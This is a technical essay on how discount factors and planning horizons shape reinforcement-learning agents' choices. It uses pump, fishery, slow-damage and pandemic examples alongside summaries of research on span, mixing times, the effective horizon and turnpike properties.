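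Even a successful run doesn't show whether an agent wants a high final balance or wants the company to survive. In its best run, Fable 5 kept customers into the final week, while GPT-5.6 Sol had none left by day 420. Customers bring in cash until the last day, so an agent with either aim would have reason to keep them. An agent that kept investing for the sake of day 600, after the run ends, would finish with less cash, and its score would look the same as that of an agent that had overspent by mistake. A test to distinguish the two aims would have to offer a gain before the deadline that leads to a loss after it, and check separately that the agent had foreseen the loss.

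## How long a horizon does an environment require?

How far ahead an agent needs to look depends on how long the effects of its choices last in its environment and how much reward its designer is willing to lose by ignoring later effects.

### The discount factor above which the best policy stops changing

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, raising γ can change the best policy only a finite number of times. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that once γ passes some threshold below 1, the same policy stays best from every starting state. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL*, call such a policy Blackwell-optimal. It also earns the highest possible long-run average reward per step.

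The result holds because a policy's value from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two different such ratios can be equal at only finitely many values of γ, and a finite problem has only finitely many policies that assign one action to each state. So there is a last value of γ below 1 at which one policy overtakes another. In a problem with infinitely many states, there may be no such value. With the prize that grows by 1 at each step, the best stopping point is γ/(1−γ), which rises without limit as γ approaches 1.

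A two-state example shows where the threshold lies. Suppose a pump earns 9 units an hour with its old valve and would earn 10 with a new one. Changing the valve in either direction takes an hour, during which the pump earns nothing. Keeping the old valve forever is worth 9/(1−γ), and changing it is worth 10γ/(1−γ). The controller should therefore change the valve when γ is above 0.9.

| Hourly earnings, old valve | Hourly earnings, new valve | γ above which changing is best | 1/(1−γ) at that point |
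|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 hours |
| 9 | 10 | 0.9 | 10 hours |
| 9.9 | 10 | 0.99 | 100 hours |
| 9.99 | 10 | 0.999 | 1,000 hours |

As the difference between the valves shrinks, the threshold approaches 1, but using too low a γ also does less harm. In the last row, a controller with γ = 0.99 keeps the wrong valve forever and loses only 0.1% of its earnings. A designer who can accept a small loss therefore doesn't need to reach the Blackwell threshold.

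### Three measures of how slow an environment is

To work out which horizon keeps the loss below a chosen amount, researchers measure how long an agent's present situation keeps affecting it. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2023) compares three measures.

The *mixing time* of a policy is the number of steps until the starting state has little effect on where the agent is likely to be. Let P^t(s′|s) be the probability of being in state s′ after t steps from state s, and let ν(s′) be the share of time the agent spends in s′ in the long run. The mixing time t_mix is the smallest t for which

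Σ |P^t(s′|s) − ν(s′)| ≤ ½

for every starting state s, where the sum runs over all states s′.

The *diameter* is the longest journey between any two states, if the agent always travels as fast as it can:

D = max over s, s′ of (min over policies of the expected number of steps from s to s′).

The *span of the optimal bias* is how much total reward a bad starting state can cost. If the best policy earns an average of ρ per step in the long run, the bias of a state s is the expected total surplus over that average when the agent starts there:

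h(s) = E[(R₁ − ρ) + (R₂ − ρ) + …].

(If the total keeps oscillating, the bias is its long-run average.) The span, written σ here, is the largest bias minus the smallest.

In the valve example, suppose the new valve earns 1 unit an hour and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent that starts with the old valve loses an hour's reward while changing it, so σ = 1. The diameter is also 1. The best policy has a mixing time of 1, because after one hour the pump always has the new valve. A policy that changes the valve every hour has an infinite mixing time, because which valve the pump has at any hour always depends on which one it started with.

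The diameter can also be misleading. Suppose a working pump breaks down after 1,000 hours on average and takes an hour to repair. The diameter is 1,000, the average number of hours it takes to get from "working" to "broken". But starting with a broken pump costs at most an hour's earnings, so σ is at most 1.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the span is at most the diameter, D, because an agent in the worst state can reach the best one in D steps or fewer on average and gives up at most 1 unit of reward per step on the way. The span is also at most eight times the mixing time of an optimal policy, because the influence of the starting state at least halves with each further mixing time. A small span doesn't guarantee a small diameter or mixing time. The diameter is infinite if the agent must leave some state for good, such as a pump's running-in period, and the slowest policy's mixing time is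 infinite if any policy alternates as in the valve example. The span is finite in both cases if the environment is *weakly communicating*, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states it leaves for good whatever it does.

### From a tolerated loss to a horizon

Wang, Wang and Yang (2022), in *Near Sample-Optimal Reduction-based Policy Learning for Average Reward MDP*, show how the span translates into a discount factor. Their agent aims for the highest average reward per step, with no discounting, but it plans by solving a discounted problem. They assume a weakly communicating environment, rewards between 0 and 1 and a span of at least 1, and set γ = 1 − ε/σ for some ε between 0 and 1. They prove that the best policy for the discounted problem earns at most 8ε less per step than the best possible average. To guarantee a loss of at most x per step, a designer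 can therefore choose

1/(1−γ) = 8σ/x.

If the agent solves the discounted problem only approximately, an error of e in its policy's discounted value adds at most 3(1−γ)e to the loss.

The 8 in the formula comes from adding two gaps of at most 4ε each. Multiplying a policy's discounted value by 1−γ puts it on the same scale as an average reward. This scaled value differs from the policy's true average reward by no more than the scaled value varies between starting states. Wang and colleagues show that this variation is at most 4ε for both the policy with the best average reward and the best discounted policy.

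Suppose fitting the new valve takes 50 hours without earnings, refitting the old one still takes one hour, and the old valve earns 5% less. The span σ is then 50, and for a tolerated loss x of 0.05 units an hour, the formula gives a horizon of 8 × 50/0.05 = 8,000 hours, or γ = 0.999875. The controller switches to the new valve if γ^50 is above 0.95, which requires a horizon of only about 975 hours. The guaranteed horizon is therefore about eight times longer than needed here, but the ratio σ/x, 1,000 hours, is very close to the horizon required.

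The ratio matters because a discounting agent treats a one-time loss of σ now as equal to a loss of σ(1−γ) at every step forever. It will accept a smaller permanent loss to avoid the one-time loss. The horizon must be long enough that σ(1−γ) is smaller than the per-step loss the designer can tolerate.

The guarantee would still hold if the diameter or eight times the mixing time replaced σ in the formula, but the horizon would be longer than necessary. For the pump that breaks down every 1,000 hours, with a tolerated loss of 0.05, the formula gives a horizon of 160 hours using the span and 160,000 hours using the diameter. For the valve, the mixing time of the slowest policy gives no finite horizon.

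Even a horizon calculated from the span can be longer than necessary, because the span includes advantages that no action can affect. Suppose a pump alternates between 10,000 hours of high demand, when it earns 1 unit an hour, and 10,000 hours of no demand, when it earns nothing, whatever the controller does. The span is 5,000, so the formula gives a horizon of 800,000 hours for a tolerated loss of 0.05, although looking ahead can't help the controller. The theorem's horizon is long enough in every weakly communicating environment, but some need a much shorter one.

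The theorem doesn't cover environments where an agent can do permanent damage. If overdriving could permanently destroy the pump, the controller couldn't get from "destroyed" back to "working", so the environment wouldn't be weakly communicating. A mistake could then lower the average reward forever, and no finite σ would limit the total reward lost.

A designer also rarely knows the span, and estimating it to within a constant factor can take an impractical amount of data. The 2025 method of Zurek and Chen avoids the problem by trying several horizons. Given n samples of each action in each state, it builds a model and solves it for every horizon 1/(1−γ) that is a power of two between √n and n. With 10,000 samples, it tries seven horizons, from 128 to 8,192 steps. For each horizon, it calculates an average reward that the resulting policy will very probably exceed, then keeps the policy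 for which this value is highest. Apart from logarithmic factors, the remaining loss shrinks in proportion to √((σ+1)/n), where σ is the span. This is the best possible rate even for a method that is given the span. A slower environment therefore requires more data as well as a longer horizon. Doubling a large span roughly doubles the samples needed for the same loss.

### Mixing times in larger environments

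In *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times*, Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) study how the mixing time changes in families of environments that grow in some respect, such as the number of tasks or the size of each task. They require at least one region to keep an interior as it grows, so that the best policy doesn't spend all its time in that region on the boundary.

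The best policy's mixing time then provably grows at least in proportion to |S|^k, where |S| is the number of states and k is positive. If k were 0.5, an environment with 100 times as many states would take at least 10 times as long to mix. The theorem doesn't give the value of k, so the growth could be much slower or faster than in this example.

The proof depends on how long the agent stays in a region on each visit. If an agent spends 10,000 steps in one region before it moves to the next, its position after 100 steps still depends on where it started. Larger regions and more bottlenecks between them make these stays longer or more numerous.

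Riemer and colleagues draw three conclusions about learning:

- An agent that evaluates a policy by averaging real rewards needs experience that represents the policy's long-run behaviour. As the environment grows, it has to wait longer for each unbiased update.
- Bootstrapping doesn't remove the wait. If the agent changes its policy sooner, its value estimates still partly reflect the old policy.
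- A standard policy update considers changing one action and then following the old policy. The old policy leads to the same long-run behaviour as before, so the update is guaranteed to improve rewards on the way there but not the long-run average.

Designers usually can't wait a full mixing time between updates, so their agents learn mostly from whatever part of the environment they are currently in. Riemer and colleagues call this myopic bias.

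One experiment used a three-dimensional grid with 1,000 cells, where the agent received 1 unit of reward for each step towards a goal and nothing otherwise. The number of goals and how long each stayed in place varied, and every agent trained for 10,000 steps. With one goal, the agent learned almost perfectly. With many goals that each lasted a long time, it did little better than random movement, which earns 0.5 per step.

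The researchers then measured mixing in sequences of Atari video games and simulated robots, using policies that others had already trained. They counted the steps it took for the average reward to settle within a given percentage of its long-run value. For a 10% error, this mixing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of games, which they raised from two to six, and to the steps spent on each, which they raised from 1,000 to 30,000. A common experiment in this field uses six games for 50 million steps each. Extrapolating from their measurements, the researchers estimate that the mixing time for that experiment is about 5 billion steps for a 10% error and 15 billion for a 5% error.

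Their argument uses half the diameter as a lower limit on the mixing time, and defines the diameter by average travel time. With that definition, the inequality fails for the pump that breaks down every 1,000 hours, which has a diameter of 1,000 and a mixing time of 1. Wang and colleagues use the same kind of two-state process to show that the mixing time doesn't limit the diameter. The inequality does hold if the diameter counts the fewest steps in which the agent could possibly get from one state to another.

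A long mixing time also doesn't mean that an agent has to plan far ahead. In the Atari sequences, the games changed on a schedule that the agent couldn't influence, so playing each game well was enough. Learning was difficult because an agent that spends millions of steps on one game may forget what it learned in the others.

### When a long task needs only a short search

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) measure how far ahead an agent has to search to find the best action when it judges each position by the average result of playing on at random. This "effective horizon" describes how hard an environment is to solve in this way and is unrelated to the discount factor.

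They define it with a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). At each step of a task with A actions, GORP tries every sequence of k actions. After each sequence, it plays at random to the end of the task, repeats this m times and averages the total rewards. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the best average and moves on to the next step. In a task of T steps, this takes

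T² × A^k × m = T² × A^(k + log_A m)

steps of experience. The effective horizon is the smallest possible value of the exponent k + log_A m, where m is the smallest number of repetitions that gives GORP at least a 50% chance of finding an optimal policy at that k. With 4 actions, k = 1 and m = 64, for example, it is 1 + 3 = 4. A 50-step task would then take 640,000 steps of experience, while trying half of all possible action sequences would take about 3 × 10³¹.

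The effective horizon can be short even if the only reward comes at the end. Suppose a task has 100 steps and two actions, and each correct action adds 1 to a score that the agent receives only after the last step. If the agent plays at random after the first step, its average score is 50.5 when the first action is correct and 49.5 when it is wrong. About 200 random games per action are enough to detect this difference reliably, so the effective horizon is about 9. But if the task gives a reward only for one exact sequence of 100 actions, random play almost never succeeds, and the effective horizon is about as long as the task.

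The pump problem similarly needs a search of only one step. Over a 100-hour rental, a random controller runs up many bills, but overdriving in the first hour still lowers its average total by 17 units. The random games have to last more than 50 hours to include the bill from that first hour, but the agent doesn't have to compare every sequence of 50 choices. The agent needs a deep search when an action helps only if skilful actions follow it. For example, a random walker falls off a tightrope, so random play makes climbing onto the rope look like a mistake.

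To find out how common such cases are, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a collection of 155 problems from standard benchmarks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on the Procgen games and 33 on the MiniGrid mazes. The problems contain no randomness and last 10 to 200 steps. They recorded every state and transition, up to tens of millions of states per problem, so they could calculate the best policy exactly. They then trained agents with two widely used learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, for 5 million steps per problem.

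In 104 of the 155 problems, the action with the best average result under random play was always optimal. The table shows how this relates to PPO's success.

| Best action under random play | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Not always optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the problems with this property and 29% of the others. Nearly all the problems needed only a very small k.

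The effective horizon also predicted how much experience the algorithms would need. Across the problems that each algorithm solved, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual amounts was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN. The best older measure, the effective planning window, reached 0.69 and 0.58. It is the number of steps of reward an agent must consider, ignoring everything later, so it treats a task with one final reward as needing a search of its full length. In one comparison, it was better than the effective horizon at predicting how adding intermediate rewards would change DQN's learning speed (0.70 against 0.35).

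The results apply to short tasks without chance events. Calculating the effective horizon requires a full table of the environment, which isn't available for most real problems, so for seven full-length Atari games the researchers could only compare how well the algorithms performed. GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two games and beat one of the two in three others, which suggests that shallow search with random play is often sufficient in longer games too.

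### Stopping too early to gather information

*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) tests discount factors on agents that must decide when to stop gathering information. In the diagnosis task, a patient has one of four conditions, and the agent can run either of two yes-or-no tests any number of times. Each test is 80% accurate and subtracts 1 unit of reward each time it is run. A correct diagnosis adds 10 units and a wrong one subtracts 50. In another task, the agent inspects four options before choosing one.

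One agent planned for reward alone, while the other also gave itself a bonus for reducing its uncertainty. The table shows the average over 500 runs for the agent with the bonus.

| γ | Tests before diagnosis | Correct diagnoses | Inspections before choice | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.8 | 86.4% | 2.1 | 59.2% |
| 0.95 | 6.1 | 89.2% | 2.1 | 60.4% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 97.2% | 5.0 | 85.6% |
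| 1 | 9.7 | 97.4% | 5.2 | 86.2% |

With a low γ, the agent still gathered information but stopped much sooner. Cooper and Velasquez attribute this to discounting, which they say cut the horizon below the number of observations needed. However, the horizon 1/(1−γ) is 20 steps at γ = 0.95, twice the number of tests that agents with a higher γ ran.

Discounting for delay offers a better explanation. The diagnosis results match an agent that keeps testing until each test favours one answer by two results at low γ (88.6% correct) and by three at high γ (96.9% correct). Diagnosing at the earlier point is worth 3.1 units. Running four more tests first is worth 3.9 units at γ = 0.99, but only 2.9 at 0.95 and 1.9 at 0.9, because the agent discounts the later diagnosis. A small change in γ can therefore reverse the decision even though the diagnosis lies well within the nominal horizon.

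The agent without the bonus ran about six tests at every γ. It searched only three steps ahead, too few to include all four extra tests, which may be why raising γ didn't help it. In a simpler task with two doors and one kind of observation, both agents succeeded at least 99% of the time at every γ. Only this simpler task supports the statement in Cooper and Velasquez's main text that performance is robust to the discount factor.

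### Episodes that outgrow the discount horizon

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that adjusts a genetic algorithm while it runs. The genetic algorithm has to find a hidden string of n bits using only the number of correct bits in each guess. At each step, the agent chooses how many new guesses to generate. Its reward is the improvement in the best guess minus the number of guesses used.

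The agent learned with a version of DQN and γ = 0.99, so 1/(1−γ) was 100 steps. With 50 bits, a good policy derived from theory took about 67 steps per run, and the agent matched it. With 100 bits, a run took about 150 steps, and the agent needed 8% more guesses than the theoretical policy. The researchers suspected the agent was giving too little weight to rewards late in the run, so they varied γ. The table shows the average number of guesses per bit, where lower is better.

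| γ | 50 bits | 100 bits | 200 bits | 300 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.61 | 6.71 | 7.72 | 8.21 |
| 0.99 | 5.43 | 6.44 | 7.05 | 8.62 |
| 0.995 | 5.01 | 5.86 | 6.72 | 7.20 |
| 0.9998 | 4.93 | 5.51 | 5.88 | 6.13 |
| 1 | 4.93 | 5.50 | 5.86 | 6.03 |
| Policy from theory | 5.48 | 5.93 | 6.24 | 6.30 |

Removing the discount made the agent better than the theoretical policy at every size. But removing it helped even with 50 bits, where runs were already shorter than 100 steps, so run length relative to 1/(1−γ) can't fully explain the improvement.

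The agent often got stuck generating one new guess at a time, which incurs a small penalty per step but takes many steps. Discounting favours this kind of policy. Suppose one policy incurs a penalty of 2 units a step for 300 steps and another incurs 8 units a step for 50 steps. The total penalties are 600 and 400, so the faster policy is better. With γ = 0.99, the discounted totals are 190 and 316, and the slower policy looks better because most of its penalties come late.

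Nguyen and colleagues found another remedy, subtracting a constant from every reward. With this change, γ = 0.99 gave better results than 0.995 or 0.9998 at all four sizes, and beat the theoretical policy each time. They attribute the improvement to more exploration. The constant also penalises long runs directly. In the example above, an extra cost of 5 units a step changes the discounted costs to 666 and 513, so the faster policy has the lower cost even at γ = 0.99.

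## What happens when the environment changes more slowly than the agent looks ahead?

The pump's maintenance bill arrives all at once, so a forecast either includes it or leaves it out. Many other losses are spread over time. Polluted soil, for instance, lowers every harvest a little until the soil recovers.

A *slow variable* is a quantity in the environment that takes many decision steps to respond or recover. Its *time constant*, τ, is the number of steps a disturbance takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size. An agent can predict a slow variable perfectly and still count only a small part of the harm its actions cause.

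### A model of slow damage

Suppose an action adds one unit of damage to the environment. Each unit of damage causes a loss of 1 per step, starting with the step after the action, and a share ρ = 1 − 1/τ of the damage persists from one step to the next. With τ = 1,000, the damage shrinks by 0.1% per step. The losses from a single action are 1, ρ, ρ² and so on, which add up to 1/(1−ρ) = τ, or 1,000.

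A planner that looks H steps beyond the present one, with discount factor γ and no terminal value, counts

γ + γ²ρ + … + γ^H ρ^(H−1) = γ(1 − (γρ)^H)/(1 − γρ).

| Discount factor γ | Future steps H | Damage counted | Share of the true total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | No cut-off | 90 | 9% |
| 0.999 | No cut-off | 500 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | No cut-off | 909 | 91% |
| 0.99 | 15 | 13.8 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 15 | 14.9 | 1.5% |
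| 1 | 200 | 181 | 18% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 632 | 63% |

With 15 future steps, removing the discount raises the count by only about 1 unit, because the cut-off still excludes nearly all the damage.

Without a cut-off, the share of the damage that the agent counts simplifies to T/(T + τ), where τ is the time constant and T = γ/(1−γ) is one step less than the usual horizon 1/(1−γ). The agent counts half the damage when T equals τ, 90% when T is 9τ, and 99% when T is 99τ.

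Now suppose the action also gains 100 units immediately. Each action loses 900 units on balance, but an agent with γ = 0.99 counts only 90 units of damage against the gain of 100, so it takes the action at every step. The damage builds up towards 1,000 units per step, the level at which new damage only replaces what decays, and the agent's net loss approaches 900 units per step.

The early results look good. The agent profits at every step until the damage exceeds 100 units, which takes 106 steps. Its running total is still about 1,350 units after 200 steps and turns negative only at step 216.

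A training window can leave out most of the damage in the same way. Suppose training uses undiscounted 200-step episodes and doesn't bootstrap at the cut-off. The return then includes about 18% of the damage from an action at the start of an episode and 5% of the damage from an action at step 150. Always acting earns 1,350 units more per episode than never acting, so an agent that can't observe the time learns to act at every step.

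### How often the agent decides

All these horizons are measured in decisions, so their length in clock time depends on how often the agent decides. With γ = 0.99 and one decision a minute, the horizon 1/(1−γ) is 100 minutes. If an engineer has the agent decide every six seconds and leaves γ unchanged, the horizon falls to 10 minutes. The damage then has a time constant of 10,000 steps instead of 1,000, so the share that the agent counts falls from 9% to 1%. A 15-step rollout shrinks from 15 minutes to 90 seconds.

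To give a reward at any particular time the same weight as before, the engineer has to raise γ to the power of the new interval divided by the old one. Here that gives 0.99^0.1, or about 0.999. A simpler conversion is

γ = 1 − Δt/T_h,

where Δt is the time between decisions and T_h is the desired horizon in clock time. This keeps 1/(1−γ) decisions equal to T_h.

The two conversions agree closely when Δt is much shorter than T_h. For T_h = 10 and Δt = 0.25, the simpler formula gives γ = 0.975. For an interval of 8, converting that value exactly gives γ = 0.44, but the simpler formula gives 0.2, which puts more of the total weight on the near future.

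Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026) used the simpler conversion in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine*. In a rotating detonation engine, one or more detonation waves travel around a ring-shaped chamber. The agent controls the fuel injection pressure in a simulated engine and has to change the number of waves without making them unstable. A wave circles the ring in about 3.7 units of simulated time, while the slowest processes behind a change in the number of waves take 10 to 100 units.

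The researchers set T_h to 10 and trained agents with six intervals from 0.25 to 8, so the horizon ranged from 40 decisions down to 1.25. They report that this worked better than keeping γ fixed but give no figures for the comparison.

The main experiment compared two ways of applying the pressure. The agent chose a separate pressure for each of 16 segments of the ring. In one version the segments stayed in place, and in the other they moved around the ring with the waves. With fixed segments, agents made 71% of the test transitions at an interval of 0.25 and 64% at 0.5, but only 8% at an interval of 1 and almost none at longer ones. With moving segments, they made between 73% and 100% of the transitions at every interval.

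An agent with fixed segments has to decide often enough to follow the waves. It then makes many decisions between an action and its slow effect, so it is harder to learn during training which decisions mattered. Moving segments follow the waves automatically, so the agent can decide less often and still act on each wave.

Agents with shorter intervals also trained on fewer episodes, because every agent trained for 800,000 decisions. That is 400 episodes at an interval of 0.25 and 12,800 at an interval of 8. Agents with short intervals therefore saw far fewer changes in the number of waves, and at least one group was still improving when training ended.

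Holme and colleagues also trained agents that set a single pressure for the whole ring, which takes longer to have an effect. They raised T_h to 100 and the interval between decisions to 10, so the horizon was ten decisions rather than the 400 it would have been at an interval of 0.25. For each target number of waves, the best of six trained agents succeeded in every test run. Shorter intervals had been less reliable in preliminary runs.

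Longer actions help with slow damage for the same reason. If the agent holds each action for ten steps, the time constant falls from 1,000 steps to about 100 decisions, and γ = 0.99 covers about half the damage instead of 9%. However, the agent can't respond to anything that happens between decisions, which is why fixed segments failed at long intervals. The moving segments that avoided this problem exist only in simulation, because real injectors stay in place and current hardware can't switch them fast enough to imitate the movement.

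### Why a short rollout can be enough

An agent can sometimes make the right choice without counting most of the damage. In many problems, long optimal plans share a structure called the *turnpike property*, which Faulwasser and Grüne (2020) review in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*. The plan first moves to the best steady state, stays close to it most of the time, and may leave it near the end. The economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow introduced the name in 1958. On a long enough journey, driving to the turnpike, a fast toll road, saves time even if it adds some distance at either end.

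For any distance ε, an optimal plan spends at most a fixed number of steps further than ε from the steady state, regardless of the plan's length. A longer plan therefore mainly adds steps in the middle.

Faulwasser and Grüne give the example of a fishery. The density of fish, x, changes at a rate of x(5 − x − u), where u is the fishing rate, and the reward rate is 2xu − 2u − x. The best steady state has x = 2.75 and u = 2.25, for a reward rate of 5.1. If the density starts at 0.5, the best plan is to not fish until the density reaches 2.75, then fish at a rate of 2.25, and switch to the maximum rate of 5 shortly before the end. At the switch, the reward rate jumps to 14.8 and the stock starts to fall. The plan ends this way because fish left in the water at the end have no value in it.

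If its rollouts are long enough, an agent that replans at every step never reaches the final rush for reward at the end of a plan, because each new plan ends later than the last.

The slow-damage model has the same structure. If the gain from acting is less than 1,000, the best long plan without discounting is to hold off at first and act only near the end, when too few steps remain for the damage to outweigh the gain. The table shows how far ahead a planner must look to choose not to act now.

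| Immediate gain from acting | True loss | Future steps needed to refrain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 11 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 106 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 693 |
| 900 | 1,000 | 2,302 |

Without discounting, a planner with 106 future steps refuses a gain of 100, as would one that looks ahead forever, although it counts only about 10% of the damage. It needs a much longer rollout to choose correctly when the gain is close to the true loss, but a mistake then does less net harm. With γ = 0.99, however, the agent never counts more than about 90 units of damage, so no rollout is long enough to make it refuse a gain of 100.

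Faulwasser and Grüne explain when a turnpike exists by comparing a plan's total loss with the loss from staying at the best steady state. Suppose the agent can always reach that state with an extra loss of at most C. Suppose also that each step further than ε from it adds an extra loss of at least a, though the agent can offset up to S of the total by running down stocks. A plan with K such steps then has an extra loss of at least Ka − S. The best plan's extra loss is at most C, so K is at most (C + S)/a, however long the plan is. This limit can still be large if a slow variable makes C large.

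In several kinds of problem, the effect of a disturbance also shrinks exponentially with its distance in time. A planner can then compute the later part of its plan less precisely without much effect on its next action. Faulwasser and Grüne describe a simulated heating problem in which the planner used a fine time grid for the near future and a coarse one for later. It controlled the temperature at a lower cost than a planner that spread a similar number of grid points more evenly.

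### Planning a pandemic response

In *Optimal Control of Pandemic Dynamics via Model Predictive Control*, Melhani, Grüne and colleagues (2026) tested different rollout lengths on a simulated epidemic. They based their model on Italy in January 2021, with 60 million people and about 22,800 in hospital. Each day, the planner chose how far to restrict social contact and how many people to vaccinate. Its objective penalized deaths, lost economic activity and any hospital load above 25,000 patients. It had a perfect model and full information about the epidemic, but no terminal value.

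The table shows the total cost over 149 days for each planning horizon.

| Planning horizon, days | Total cost | Difference from the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 179,214,867 | 267,674 |
| 14 | 178,986,027 | 38,834 |
| 28 | 178,949,225 | 2,032 |
| 35 | 178,947,193 | 0 |
| 49 | 178,951,068 | 3,875 |
| 70 | 178,950,115 | 2,922 |

Extending the horizon beyond about four weeks made almost no difference to the cost in this scenario. The cost was lowest with a 35-day horizon, but the researchers attribute the slight rise beyond that to their optimisation software, which sometimes found a slightly worse plan when there were more days to plan. The results therefore don't show that 35 days is better than 70.

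Even the seven-day horizon cost only 0.15% more than the best one. Melhani and colleagues explain that the hospitals were already so full that every planner locked down immediately, and the planners differed only in when they reopened.

The cost formula also makes the difference look small. The economic penalty is at most 8,000 a day, so a full lockdown for all 149 days would add only 1.2 million to a total of 179 million. With the 35-day horizon, the number of patients never exceeded 25,000, so nearly all the cost came from deaths, most of them during the initial lockdown. Yet the extra cost of the seven-day horizon equals the economic penalty for 33 days of full lockdown.

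The researchers also examined complete plans of 30, 60, 90 and 120 days. In each, the planner reopened the economy too early as the last day approached, because it didn't count infections, hospital admissions or deaths after that day. A government that followed a 30-day plan to the end would therefore reopen too early. The planner in the main experiment avoided this by replanning every day. With the 35-day horizon, it kept the full lockdown for about 45 days and then reopened gradually.

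Melhani and colleagues call the lockdown phase the turnpike. By Faulwasser and Grüne's definition, the turnpike would be the best steady state, which in this model is an open economy with no disease. Melhani's team shows the pattern numerically but doesn't prove that the model meets the conditions for it.

The experiment also doesn't test how the planner handles the slowest-changing variables in the model. Immunity fades with a time constant of 1,000 days after infection and 500 days after vaccination. Both are much longer than the 149 simulated days, so most of the effects of fading immunity would appear after the experiment ended.

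### Putting a price on what is left at the end

A planner has no reason to sacrifice later rewards at the end of its plan if it correctly values the state it leaves behind. In the fishery, that value is about 1.27 units of reward per unit of fish density, which is the rate at which a little more fish would add to future rewards at the best steady state. If the planner counts the remaining fish at this value, the final rush to catch them no longer increases its total.

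A planner can use a *Lagrange multiplier* as its terminal value, and a designer can calculate this multiplier by solving for the best steady state, without planning a whole path. In *On the Turnpike Property and the Receding-Horizon Method for Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control*, Breiten and Pfeiffer (2018) prove that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, the gap between such a planner's path and the ideal one shrinks exponentially as its rollouts get longer.

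The part of their limit that depends on the starting state is proportional to e^(−λ(2T − s)), where T is the rollout length and s is the time between plans. The rate λ must be lower than the rate at which the system settles under the best possible control. If a slow variable keeps λ at 0.001 per step, the rollout must be 1,000 steps longer to reduce this part by 86%. A slow system may therefore need long rollouts for high accuracy, even with a good price.

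In the slow-damage model, the correct penalty is 1,000 for each unit of damage left at the end of the rollout. An undiscounted planner with this penalty counts the full loss, whatever the rollout length. With γ = 0.99 and 15 future steps, the penalty raises the share of the loss that the planner counts from 1.4% to 86%.

The agent wouldn't learn this price by estimating values with γ = 0.99. It would learn a price of about 90, which gives the 9% that a planner with no cut-off counts. The designer has to set this price separately or have the agent learn it with a higher discount factor.

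The designer also has to know which variables to assign a value to and how slowly they recover. If the designer believed the time constant was 500 steps, an undiscounted planner looking 15 steps ahead would count only 51% of the damage. Melhani and colleagues used no terminal value because they think one is too difficult to construct for most complex epidemic models.

### Running down a stock that grows slowly

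Replanning and longer rollouts can correct errors that arise when a planner leaves out what happens after its cut-off. They don't help if the discount factor itself makes it optimal to use up a slow-growing resource. The mathematician Colin Clark analysed this problem in the 1970s for fish and other animals that people harvest.

Suppose every fish earns the same profit whenever the agent catches it, and the agent can catch any number at once. If it leaves a stock of size s, the stock grows by F(s) before the next harvest. One more fish left in the water adds 1 + F′(s) fish to the next harvest, where F′(s) is the extra growth from that fish. The agent gains by catching it now if

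γ(1 + F′(s)) < 1.

Suppose also that each extra fish adds less growth as the stock gets larger, so F′ has its highest value, r, when the stock is close to zero. The best plan removes the entire stock exactly when γ(1 + r) ≤ 1. This is equivalent to δ ≥ r, where δ = 1/γ − 1 is the agent's discount rate and r is the stock's fastest proportional growth rate.

Suppose a sea can hold 10,000 fish and F(s) = 0.001s(1 − s/10,000), so r is 0.1% per step. The table shows how many fish the agent leaves after each harvest and how many it can then catch at every step. The last row is for an agent that maximises its average catch per step.

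| Discount factor γ | Fish left after each harvest | Later catch per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9995 | 2,499 | 1.87 |
| 0.9999 | 4,500 | 2.48 |
| Average catch | 5,000 | 2.50 |

If each fish earns 1 and γ = 0.99, catching all 10,000 fish immediately is worth 10,000. Catching 5,000 now and 2.5 at every later step is worth only about 5,250. The agent therefore catches every fish, even though it knows exactly how they reproduce and looks ahead without a cut-off. Replanning wouldn't change this, because geometric discounting is time-consistent.

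If fish get more expensive to catch as they become scarce, the agent has another reason to leave some, because a larger stock makes later harvests cheaper. It won't remove the whole stock if the last fish cost more to catch than they sell for.

### Maximising the average reward

A designer can avoid choosing a discount factor by making the agent maximise its long-run average reward per step. In the fishery, such an agent keeps 5,000 fish however slowly they reproduce. In the slow-damage model, acting at every step gives a long-run average of the gain minus 1,000, so the agent does so only if the gain is more than 1,000.

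But any single loss disappears from a long-run average if the environment eventually recovers. An agent could remove 9,990 of the 10,000 fish, wait about 6,900 steps for the stock to recover to 5,000, and still have the best possible average. To rule this out, the designer can compare policies that have the same average by their total surplus above that average. The same quantity is used to define the span of an environment.

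A short sample can also mislead an agent that learns the average from experience. In the slow-damage example with a gain of 100, always acting averages almost +7 per step over the first 200 steps, but −900 per step in the long run.

Planning for a good long-run average is difficult too, because a rollout still has to end somewhere. *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation* (Schwenkel, Hadorn and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for systems that do best by repeating a cycle. In its example, a system can wait at a cost of 1 per step, or enter a cycle at a one-time cost of 1. The cost within the cycle alternates between 0 and 1.5, averaging 0.75 per step, so the system should enter it immediately.

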